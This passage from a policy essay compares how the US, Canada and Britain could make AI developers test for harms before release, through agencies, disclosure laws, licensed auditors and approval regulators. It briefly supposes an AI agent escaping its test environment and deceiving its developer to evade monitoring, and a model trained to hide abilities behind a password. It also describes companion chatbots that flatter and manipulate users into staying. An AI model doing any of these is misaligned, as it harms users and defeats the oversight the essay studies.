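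The exemption also rewards the wrong companies. A company that openly offers therapy may have to pay for clinical trials, while one that offers friendship can launch its app without them. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that relied largely on scripted replies, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Companion apps with far less evidence behind them stayed on sale.

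### Civil rights and consumer finance agencies

The argument for using existing agencies should be strongest for discrimination in hiring and lending, because the law is old and the methods of measurement are well established. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. An employer can break this law unintentionally, through what lawyers call disparate impact, if its selection method screens out one group disproportionately and the employer cannot show that the method is related to the job. Under federal guidelines from 1978, investigators generally look for a group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If a résumé screener passes 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below that threshold, and the employer may have to show that the screener is related to the job.

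No agency has to approve the screener before an employer uses it. But an employer that knows about the four-fifths rule has a good reason to test the screener against that rule beforehand, and to ask the seller for test results.

That pressure has weakened since 2025. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI and disparate impact from its website that January. In April President Trump ordered all agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest possible priority, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close its pending ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the ban on discrimination in lending, proposed in November 2025 to drop disparate impact from its rules. These changes matter a great deal for AI because models rarely have intent, and disparate impact is usually the only kind of discrimination that testing their outputs can reveal.

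The employment statute has not changed, and workers can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man is suing the maker of hiring software that he says rejected him from more than a hundred jobs. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the age-discrimination claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants. Private lawsuits can keep up some of the pressure to test, but only after someone has been denied a job and found a lawyer.

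### Government as a buyer

A government can also require tests as a customer. The White House Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether a veteran receives a disability benefit. The agency must design tests that reflect how the system is likely to perform in the real world, and write an impact assessment that covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. If the seller will not hand over the model or its data, the agency can test the system by querying it and studying the answers.

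Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and under the memorandum they must stop using high-impact systems that fall short. The memorandum covers societal harm, but less fully than the Biden memorandum it replaced, which had separately required agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. Each agency does its own testing, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. In December 2025 the budget office added a requirement that agencies buying language models ask for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in their contracts.

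Canada has had a similar scheme for longer. Before a federal department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, though good safeguards can lower the score slightly. At Level II and above, experts must review the system, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The department must test the system's data for unintended bias and must publish the assessment before the system goes live. The government revised the underlying directive in June 2025 and gave older systems until June 2026 to meet the new requirements.

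Publication makes the Canadian scheme easier for outsiders to check than the American one. But the questionnaire records what officials know about their own project, and they could fill in most of it without measuring how often the system is wrong.

Both schemes apply only to governments' own use of AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs might have to test a companion chatbot before offering it to lonely veterans, if the chatbot's output affected their safety. A company could sell the same chatbot to teenagers without testing it. In Canada, a bill that would have regulated private companies' high-impact AI died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

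### The British approach

The United Kingdom's general policy is to rely on existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked each regulator to apply them in its own field. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in lending, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. The white paper gave regulators no new powers. The Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

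British regulators have one useful power that the FTC lacks. Under data protection law, a company must assess the risks before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can act if the company fails to do so. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot inside the Snapchat app. It provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks, particularly those to users aged 13 to 17, before launch. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

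The ICO's intervention over Snap's My AI is some evidence that an existing regulator can reach a companion-like product that makes no medical claim. But the ICO stepped in months after the launch, when millions of people already had the chatbot. It was also concerned with what Snap did with teenagers' data, and a company could satisfy the ICO on that without finding out whether teenagers were becoming dependent on the chatbot.

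Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires many services to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. The act covers services that let users share content with one another or search the web, so a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by extending the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would cover encouraging suicide, which is illegal in Britain, but not legal behaviour such as pleading with a teenager not to log off.

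### Who could test a companion chatbot?

Suppose an American company is about to release a companion chatbot for teenagers, which it advertises as a friend who is always there. The FDA has no authority unless the company claims that the chatbot treats loneliness as an illness, or treats depression or another medical condition. The EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have no role because the chatbot is not used for hiring or lending. If the company put the chatbot in a stuffed bear, the Consumer Product Safety Commission might get involved, but mainly to check whether the bear could cause physical injury.

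No federal agency can make this company test for dependence before it sells the product. The FTC comes closest, but it could require tests before launch only if the company were already under an order like Rite Aid's. It could demand any test results the company has, and after the launch it could sue over a false claim or an unfair practice. It also enforces a law that requires parents' consent before a company collects data from children under 13, but that law doesn't cover a fifteen-year-old.

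Critics of relying on existing agencies think this gap is typical. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation of the industry, points out that the FDA is powerful because a drug company cannot market a drug without its approval. AI companies need no such approval, except in a few special cases such as the certification of cloud services that hold federal data. The makers of general-purpose models are especially hard for existing agencies to regulate, because they can sell the same model to a bank, a clinic and a companion app without being a lender, a device maker or a toy company.

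Agencies cannot easily reinterpret their existing statutes to fill the gap, either. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. If the FDA announced that emotional companionship was a medical use, the companies would sue and have a good chance of winning.

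Supporters can reply that this calls for a few narrow statutes rather than a new agency. Congress could tell the FTC to require tests of companion chatbots for minors, or extend the FDA's authority to chatbots that behave like therapists. The Stanford scholars similarly suggest making companies offer a separate version of a chatbot designated for therapeutic use, which regulators could hold to stricter standards. They would also appoint an independent evaluator, modelled on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's programme for testing facial recognition. Developers would have to give evaluators access to the version the public uses, since it often behaves differently from the one researchers can reach.

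Legislatures have shown they can act on a narrow subject. MLex reported that by June 2026 more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven had passed rules on how chatbots interact with minors. By then, families and vulnerable users had also brought at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies. But most of this activity concerns chatbots' output, such as encouragement of self-harm or sexual content, rather than what their makers must find out before release. A bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in April would bar minors from using companion chatbots. Some reformers instead want a regulator to approve such products before sale.

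Narrow statutes can also multiply. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She warned that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to comply with and would protect few children. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A single federal statute would avoid the patchwork, but Congress has not passed one.

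Even a good set of narrow statutes would have trouble with faults in the underlying model. If a model reasons less well in Bengali, the clinic, the bank and the companion app that license it will all have the same problem, and each of their regulators would have to discover it separately. The FDA has raised a possible solution for its own field, a voluntary programme on which it sought comments until October 2026. A model's developer could give the agency a confidential file about the model, which reviewers could consult whenever a device maker applied to sell a product built on it. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe. Other agencies could copy the idea, but the developer of a general-purpose model could decline to take part, and none of these agencies would be responsible for testing the model itself.

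## The case for disclosure laws and licensed outside auditors

Supporters of disclosure laws would let each company design its own tests, because it knows its models best. They would require the company to publish its safety plan and test results, and punish it for lying about them. Newer proposals add outside auditors to check the company's work.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom set up, called this approach "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that because AI changes so quickly, an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious risks. On their account, a disclosure law gives officials evidence in the meantime, and they can set standards once they know enough.

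A law binds a careful company's rivals too, so the company loses less by being open. The law also lets competitors avoid the antitrust risk of a voluntary agreement.

### California's SB 53

The best-known example is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient. The law therefore largely makes an existing practice mandatory. It is milder than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year earlier. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's requirements that developers undergo annual third-party audits and be able to fully shut down their models.

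SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law would normally not cover a company that builds a companion chatbot on a model licensed from someone else.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework describes how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before deploying a model, and how it uses outside evaluators. The company sets its own thresholds and can weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law only requires the company to describe its approach to outside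 evaluation, a company could arguably comply by explaining that it does very little of it.

A developer must also publish a report by the time it deploys each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders took part. A system card with this information is enough. Since the developer can publish on launch day, the public may have no chance to respond to a worrying result before the model is out. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted report for five years.

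After release, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it. The escape could still count if the agent had deceived the developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

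SB 53 also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. An engineer who found that a model made teenagers dependent on it would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, and making teenagers dependent may not be illegal.

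Only the state attorney general can enforce the reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. Singer and colleagues, by contrast, write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. ARI seems more accurate about SB 53 itself, which lets the state read companies' reports and punish false statements but doesn't require audits.

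The first year gives little evidence that disclosure has made models safer, and oversight still relies far more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose. Singer and colleagues report that once-hypothetical risks are now documented concerns, as models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. They advise California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies such laws should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

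New York and Illinois have followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. Singer and colleagues describe both states' frameworks as similar to SB 53, so both probably do little about biased hiring software.

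### What counts as catastrophic

Nearly everything a developer must assess under SB 53 depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The statute means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

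- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot encourages 200 isolated users to harm themselves over a year, the harm falls outside the definition. The number of victims is four times the threshold, but they were hurt in separate conversations, and the chatbot did nothing on the list. The definition also excludes a model that leads employers to reject thousands of qualified women, and one that recites people's home addresses. The developer would not have to test for any of these harms, or publish the results if it did.

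Even the ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its own framework. If a developer lied about bias testing in the same system card, the attorney general would have to use ordinary consumer-protection law.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Two proposals in Congress would build on the state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Both use almost the same definition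 of catastrophic risk as SB 53, but they differ on several important points.

| | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Outside checks | None required | Licensed auditor, every six months | Annual audit for large developers, plus a licensed auditor for very large ones |
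| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laws it overrides | Local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers | State laws aimed at model development, for three years | State rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
| Required tests for societal harm | None | None | None |

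The main addition is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by government to check a developer's practices. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) argues that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator and use the same technology as the developers. Under the June draft, CAISI would license IVOs, and CAISI's funding would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act assigns licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

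Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation that wants a licence as an independent verification organisation (IVO) must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, its methods and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. Each very large developer then hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

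Developers below the top tier have lighter duties. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework and, unlike an IVO, does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. The June draft would have given one licensed organisation both jobs.

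The IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes beyond disclosure but is not approval regulation, because a company can launch a new model without waiting for the IVO's next report. The government could step in only in an emergency. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. A company that defies the order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day. The secretary could not use this power against a model that was merely discriminatory or addictive.

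Neither proposal has become law. According to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, many observers thought the June draft unlikely to pass because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. The leaders of two large unions answered the draft with a "hard no". The narrower FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

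### The missing harms

According to Insurance Journal, the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the June draft did not address discrimination in housing and employment, harm to young people's mental health, or AI companions. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. The proposal focuses on catastrophe partly because of how it came about. LawAI, a legal research institute that commented on the draft, says the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld in spring 2026, moved Trahan to support the proposal.

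Scott Peters, one of the draft's Democratic supporters, said it "will not address all of the issues" that families and businesses will face, in a statement that Obernolte's office published with the draft. Congress is considering some of those issues separately. On 29 June the House passed the KIDS Act, which would make chatbots tell minors that they are talking to an AI system, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). But that disclosure rule would not require anyone to test before release whether a chatbot will make minors dependent on it.

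The June draft would have made it difficult for states to fill a gap in federal law. It would have overridden state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Insurance Journal reported that states could not have required testing before release. A state could therefore have punished a landlord for using a biased tenant-screening tool, but could not have made the model's developer test it for bias. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which can help outsiders look for bias and privacy problems.

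The FRONTIER Act leaves states more room to regulate. It overrides their rules on disclosure and outside auditing only where those concern catastrophic risk, and it expressly lets them protect minors from harmful AI systems. A state could probably still require a developer to test for racial bias or teenage dependence, though companies would have some arguments against such a law. The bill preserves state laws on the use of AI only if they impose no duties on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". Its section on incident reporting also covers "safety or security incidents" in general, so a state might be unable to make developers report a failed safeguard that had harmed adults.

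### Extending the model to mental health

*Proposed California Regulation*, a draft law on the website of the journalist Jacob Ward, would apply outside verification directly to one societal harm, damage to mental health. Each year, developers of large models would have to let outside researchers examine their safeguards against self-harm, emotional manipulation, dependence and addictive patterns of use. The researchers would come from three separate university campuses, and a new state office would vet them.

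Developers would have to give these researchers secure access to relevant conversation logs, internal test results and red-teaming reports. The researchers would also look at business strategy and performance targets that might lead a company to make the risks worse. This is sensible because a team whose bonuses depend on hours of use has a reason to make it hard for teenagers to end a conversation. European law already gives vetted researchers a similar right to data from large online platforms.

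A company that complied would get some protection from state penalties for psychological harm it could not have foreseen, and could sell to California's public bodies. One that refused would face fines, and after repeated violations the state could suspend its model in California. The draft also covers companies that "substantially modify" a model above a size the state would set, so it might reach some makers of companion apps as well as the developers that supply them.

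The draft has weaknesses as a plan for pre-release testing. Validation is annual and isn't tied to launches, so a company could release a new chatbot months before any researcher examined it. The researchers must decide whether safeguards "meaningfully" reduce known risks, but the draft doesn't say how large a reduction would be enough. The draft is also far from becoming law. Its briefing packet, *Independent Validation of AI Mental-Health Safety Measures Act*, argues that SB 53 relies on unverified promises to address dependence and manipulation, and is still asking lawmakers to sponsor the draft.

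### Who pays the auditor

The most serious objection to outside auditing is that auditors go easy on the clients who pay them. In 2000, Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its books and $27 million for other work, and it collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

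There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the state regulator changed this for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Those under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

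The FRONTIER Act includes some of these remedies. In the annual audits, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The under secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and can order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to act. This exception gives IVOs a reason to report problems. The June draft lacked it, so an IVO could have lost its licence even after reporting a problem that the developer ignored.

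But the developer still chooses its own auditor. Only a handful of companies are likely to meet the threshold for very large developers, so an IVO that offends one of them could lose a large part of its income. People hurt by a catastrophe could not sue an IVO for carelessness, because the bill allows such lawsuits only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. This immunity removes one of the usual penalties for sloppy work, though supporters can reasonably answer that no small auditor would accept the risk of a billion-dollar claim.

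Finding independent experts may be just as hard. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of Singer's co-writers has joined Anthropic and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. An auditor who hopes to make the same move has a reason to be lenient even if the client pays nothing. Congress could at least adopt the main lesson from Gujarat by having the under secretary assign each IVO and pay it from fees that all the developers share. The mental-health draft has a similar gap because it requires researchers from three campuses but doesn't say who would pay them.

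## The case for a new regulator that can withhold approval

Even an independent auditor can usually only report its findings, and the developer can release the model anyway. Some reformers therefore want a regulator that can keep a model or product off the market until its maker shows it is acceptable. Andrew Tutt proposed such a regulator in a 2017 law review article, "An FDA for Algorithms", and the idea spread after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 the emeritus professor Gary Marcus asked Congress for an agency that would weigh the risks of large-scale AI deployments against their benefits.

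Supporters of a regulator with this power mainly argue that companies otherwise have a financial reason to avoid looking for evidence of harm. Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot suspects that lonely teenagers will come to depend on it. A six-month trial might confirm this, and the results could later be used against the company in a lawsuit. If the company has only promised to test, or only has to publish the results it has, its cheapest option is to skip the trial. If a regulator requires the trial for approval, the company can't sell the chatbot without running it.

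### How a veto changes the research

Carpenter and Ezell explain why approval regulation has much of its effect before the regulator decides. A regulator normally wants stronger evidence before a launch than the company does. The company knows this, so it runs more tests and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely than it otherwise would.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the maker would earn $10 million from a safe chatbot and lose $15 million from a harmful one, through lawsuits and lost customers. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its chatbot is harmful. If it launches without a trial, it can expect to make $2.5 million (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15). If it first runs a trial that reliably identifies a harmful chatbot, and launches only a safe one, it can expect $7 million minus the cost of the trial. The company therefore gains from running the trial if it costs less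 than $4.5 million.

If a regulator refuses every chatbot that has not been through a trial, the company will earn nothing without one, so it will pay up to $7 million for the trial. A trial that costs $6 million will happen only if the regulator has a veto. But a veto can also harm the public, because if the trial costs $8 million, the company will abandon a chatbot that was probably safe.

Companies that expect to apply for approval again also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Drug companies earn the most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so even a rich one needs the regulator to trust it. Large AI developers release new models often, which should give them a similar reason to be honest with the agency. The incentive is weaker for a start-up with one companion app and eighteen months of funding.

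The veto also helps the regulator set testing standards. Its reviewers need particular results to make their decision, so they can insist on particular methods and check that the company followed them. After approval, the regulator can still demand further trials, change the warnings on the label or withdraw the product.

### A scheme in detail

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes such a scheme for frontier models, adapted mostly from the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. A new Federal AI Administration would sit inside the Energy Department. A developer would need the agency's approval for any model it planned to train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted in SB 53. The agency could also require approval for a somewhat smaller model if its design was unusual.

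| Stage | What the developer provides | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate of the computing power it will use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | The design, training data, timetable, predicted capabilities, and safety and security measures | Whether training may start |
| During training | Test results from intermediate versions of the model | Whether training may continue, and what the finished model must satisfy |
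| Before release | Experiments and arguments that address each requirement | Whether the developer may release the model, and for which uses |
| After release | Incident reports and repeated tests | Whether the certificate remains valid |

While the model is in training, the agency draws up a list of requirements and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The FAA's requirements are very specific. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32.

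Salvador's list would cover societal harms such as bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic risks. A model for the general public might have to score well on BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions. A model used only by the developer's staff might face fewer bias requirements.

The developer runs the experiments, and a board of agency officials and independent experts checks them. The agency has full access to the model. Its staff watch some experiments, repeat others without telling the developer in advance which ones, and can add their own tests. If the evidence that the model meets a requirement is insufficient, the board can ask for more. If the board concludes that the model cannot meet it, the developer must either change the model and redo many of the tests, or narrow the planned use.

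An approved model comes with a card that lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. The developer must keep testing the model, report incidents, and tell the agency when it plans to retrain the model to fix a safety problem. The agency can fine the developer, inspect its sites, and suspend or revoke the certificate.

This scheme certifies models but not the products other companies build on them, so the maker of the companion chatbot would need no approval. The card could still offer teenagers some protection. If the developer wanted to supply its model to companion apps for minors, the board could forbid that use or demand evidence about dependence, although the apps' personas might not exist yet.

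Salvador sorts the scheme's difficulties by seriousness and judges five of them "deep". Nobody has a complete list of the requirements a model must meet to be fit for release, or reliable experiments to test each one. More efficient training could let dangerous models fall below the computing threshold. Reviews could also slow American developers while foreign ones catch up.

The remaining serious problem is unauthorised release. A developer could submit one model and sell another, or train a model to hide its abilities from anyone who does not enter a password. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned of this in 2015 because an employee defied instructions and told them.

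*Certified Safe* recommends that work begin well before any approval law on improving the tests, drafting the requirements for release, and finding ways to track large amounts of computing power. By the time a law took effect, the government would also need legal protection for whistleblowers, a better trigger for review than computing power, cheaper procedures, and strong security for developers' secrets.

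The comparison with aircraft slightly overstates how well regulatory approval works. Salvador points out that American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010. That count excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX after Boeing persuaded it to waive a requirement and concealed what the company knew about unsafe systems. An agency with a veto can still approve a dangerous product if the applicant controls the evidence.

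### Three proposals and what they would gate

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models above the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

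The bill sets no pass mark, however. The department could enforce testing but could not refuse approval, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The senators' 2023 framework went further. As Guha and colleagues describe it, an independent body would have licensed sophisticated general-purpose models and AI for high-risk uses.

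The Risk Evaluation Act covers societal harm only in general terms. It requires the department to study incidents that include loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. It does not mention biased answers or teenagers' dependence on chatbots.

The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* examines what an FDA-like agency would need, but leaves open exactly what should require its approval. The FDA controls the marketing of drugs, but for AI products, controlling sales instead might raise fewer free-speech problems. The institute is sceptical of computing thresholds because a system's risk depends heavily on where people use it. The alternatives it lists include sorting systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, and giving different duties to companies at different points in the supply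 chain. Splitting duties would suit the companion chatbot well, because the model's developer could answer for stereotypes and leaked addresses, and the app's maker for users' dependence on it.

The AI Now Institute argues that penalties from agencies such as the FTC are little more than a routine business expense for the largest AI companies. It therefore looks to the FDA's stronger powers, such as banning people from the industry for falsifying records and stopping suspect imports at the border. The institute also advises Congress to give a new agency explicit authority to interpret unclear parts of its statute, since courts no longer defer to agencies on such questions. Such an agency could cover any societal harm that Congress assigned to it.

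The proposal aimed most directly at societal harm is *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. It treats AI companions as a public health problem with three layers. Some companions lack basic safeguards and have encouraged users to harm themselves. Many use flattery and emotional appeals to keep people talking; one told a departing user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Companions that always reassure children may also keep them from learning to handle the disagreement and embarrassment that come with real friendship.

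Bernstein would require companies to show before launch that an AI companion stays within safeguards, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. She doesn't expect any company to do this on its own, since a less addictive bot would lose users to its rivals. Regulators would look at a product's effect on health, whatever its maker intended, which would close the gap that lets companion apps avoid the FDA's rules by making no medical claim. She leaves open whether the FDA, the FTC or a new body should review the products.

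Bernstein considers recall the most urgent power because many companion bots are already on sale. Carmakers can now carry out some recalls by sending a software fix to every vehicle, and a chatbot's maker could disable a harmful feature in the same way. She argues that bills to ban companion bots for minors would work as recalls, because a company could bring its product back after making it safe. Refusal need not be final either. More than a third of drug applications first receive a letter listing their deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

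The weak point is the third layer of harm. A company could show in a few months that its bot does not encourage self-harm. But the company might have to follow children for years to show that the bot does not stunt their social development, and it could hardly do that with a product that no child may use. If regulators took this requirement literally, the recall would work much like a permanent ban.

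| Proposal | What it gates | What the company must show | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Release of models above a computing threshold | That it took part in the testing | A few broad categories |
| AI Now Institute | Undecided; possibly sale, or uses that pose high risks | Whatever the new agency's rules require | Whatever Congress assigns |
| Bernstein | Sale of AI companions, with recall of existing ones | Working safeguards, no excessive use, no displacement of relationships | The main purpose |

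### General-purpose models and constant updates

Approval works best when the regulator knows what a product is for. Car regulators, for instance, design crash tests to resemble common accidents. Guha and colleagues point out that the large models behind today's chatbots are "taskless", and that even their developers may not know every use when they finish training. A regulator cannot test a model for thousands of uses, and a general test may reveal little about any of them.

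One reply is to approve a model only for named uses, as in Salvador's scheme, but such limits are hard to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulation relies on professionals who control how patients get medicines. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose a licence, but no professional controls whether a teenager uses a general chatbot for companionship.

It would be easier to require approval for the finished product, because a companion app has a purpose, an audience and a design that a regulator can examine. But Bernstein notes that companion features have spread to general products such as ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI. A workable law would have to define a companion by what it does, such as remembering what a user confides and claiming to have feelings. Otherwise a company could avoid review by calling its product an assistant.

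A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer may alter a chatbot every week, so the regulator has to decide which changes need a new application. Under rules that are too strict, a company that finds its chatbot encouraging self-harm may have to wait for permission to fix it, while lax rules mean the company could pass the review with a restrained chatbot and make it more possessive a month later.

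The FDA, which had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, has partly addressed the problem of products that change after approval. It has begun to let makers describe future changes in their original application. Guha and colleagues explain that they can then make those changes without applying again, but cannot move the device to a new group of patients. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers could retrain a model for safety while it stayed on sale, as long as they told the agency and, after significant changes, repeated some of the tests. A regulator of companion apps could similarly allow safety fixes immediately and review any change to a bot's memory, personality or methods of keeping users talking.

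### Open weights and scarce staff

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall the copies. This is partly an argument for requiring approval, because the regulator's last chance to act is before publication. Salvador would have testers try such retraining before a developer could publish the weights.

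An American regulator would have little power over weights that a foreign developer publishes. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval in one country can work well without international coordination. Guha and colleagues warn that small models keep catching up with larger ones, so a computing threshold will miss more and more of the models that matter.

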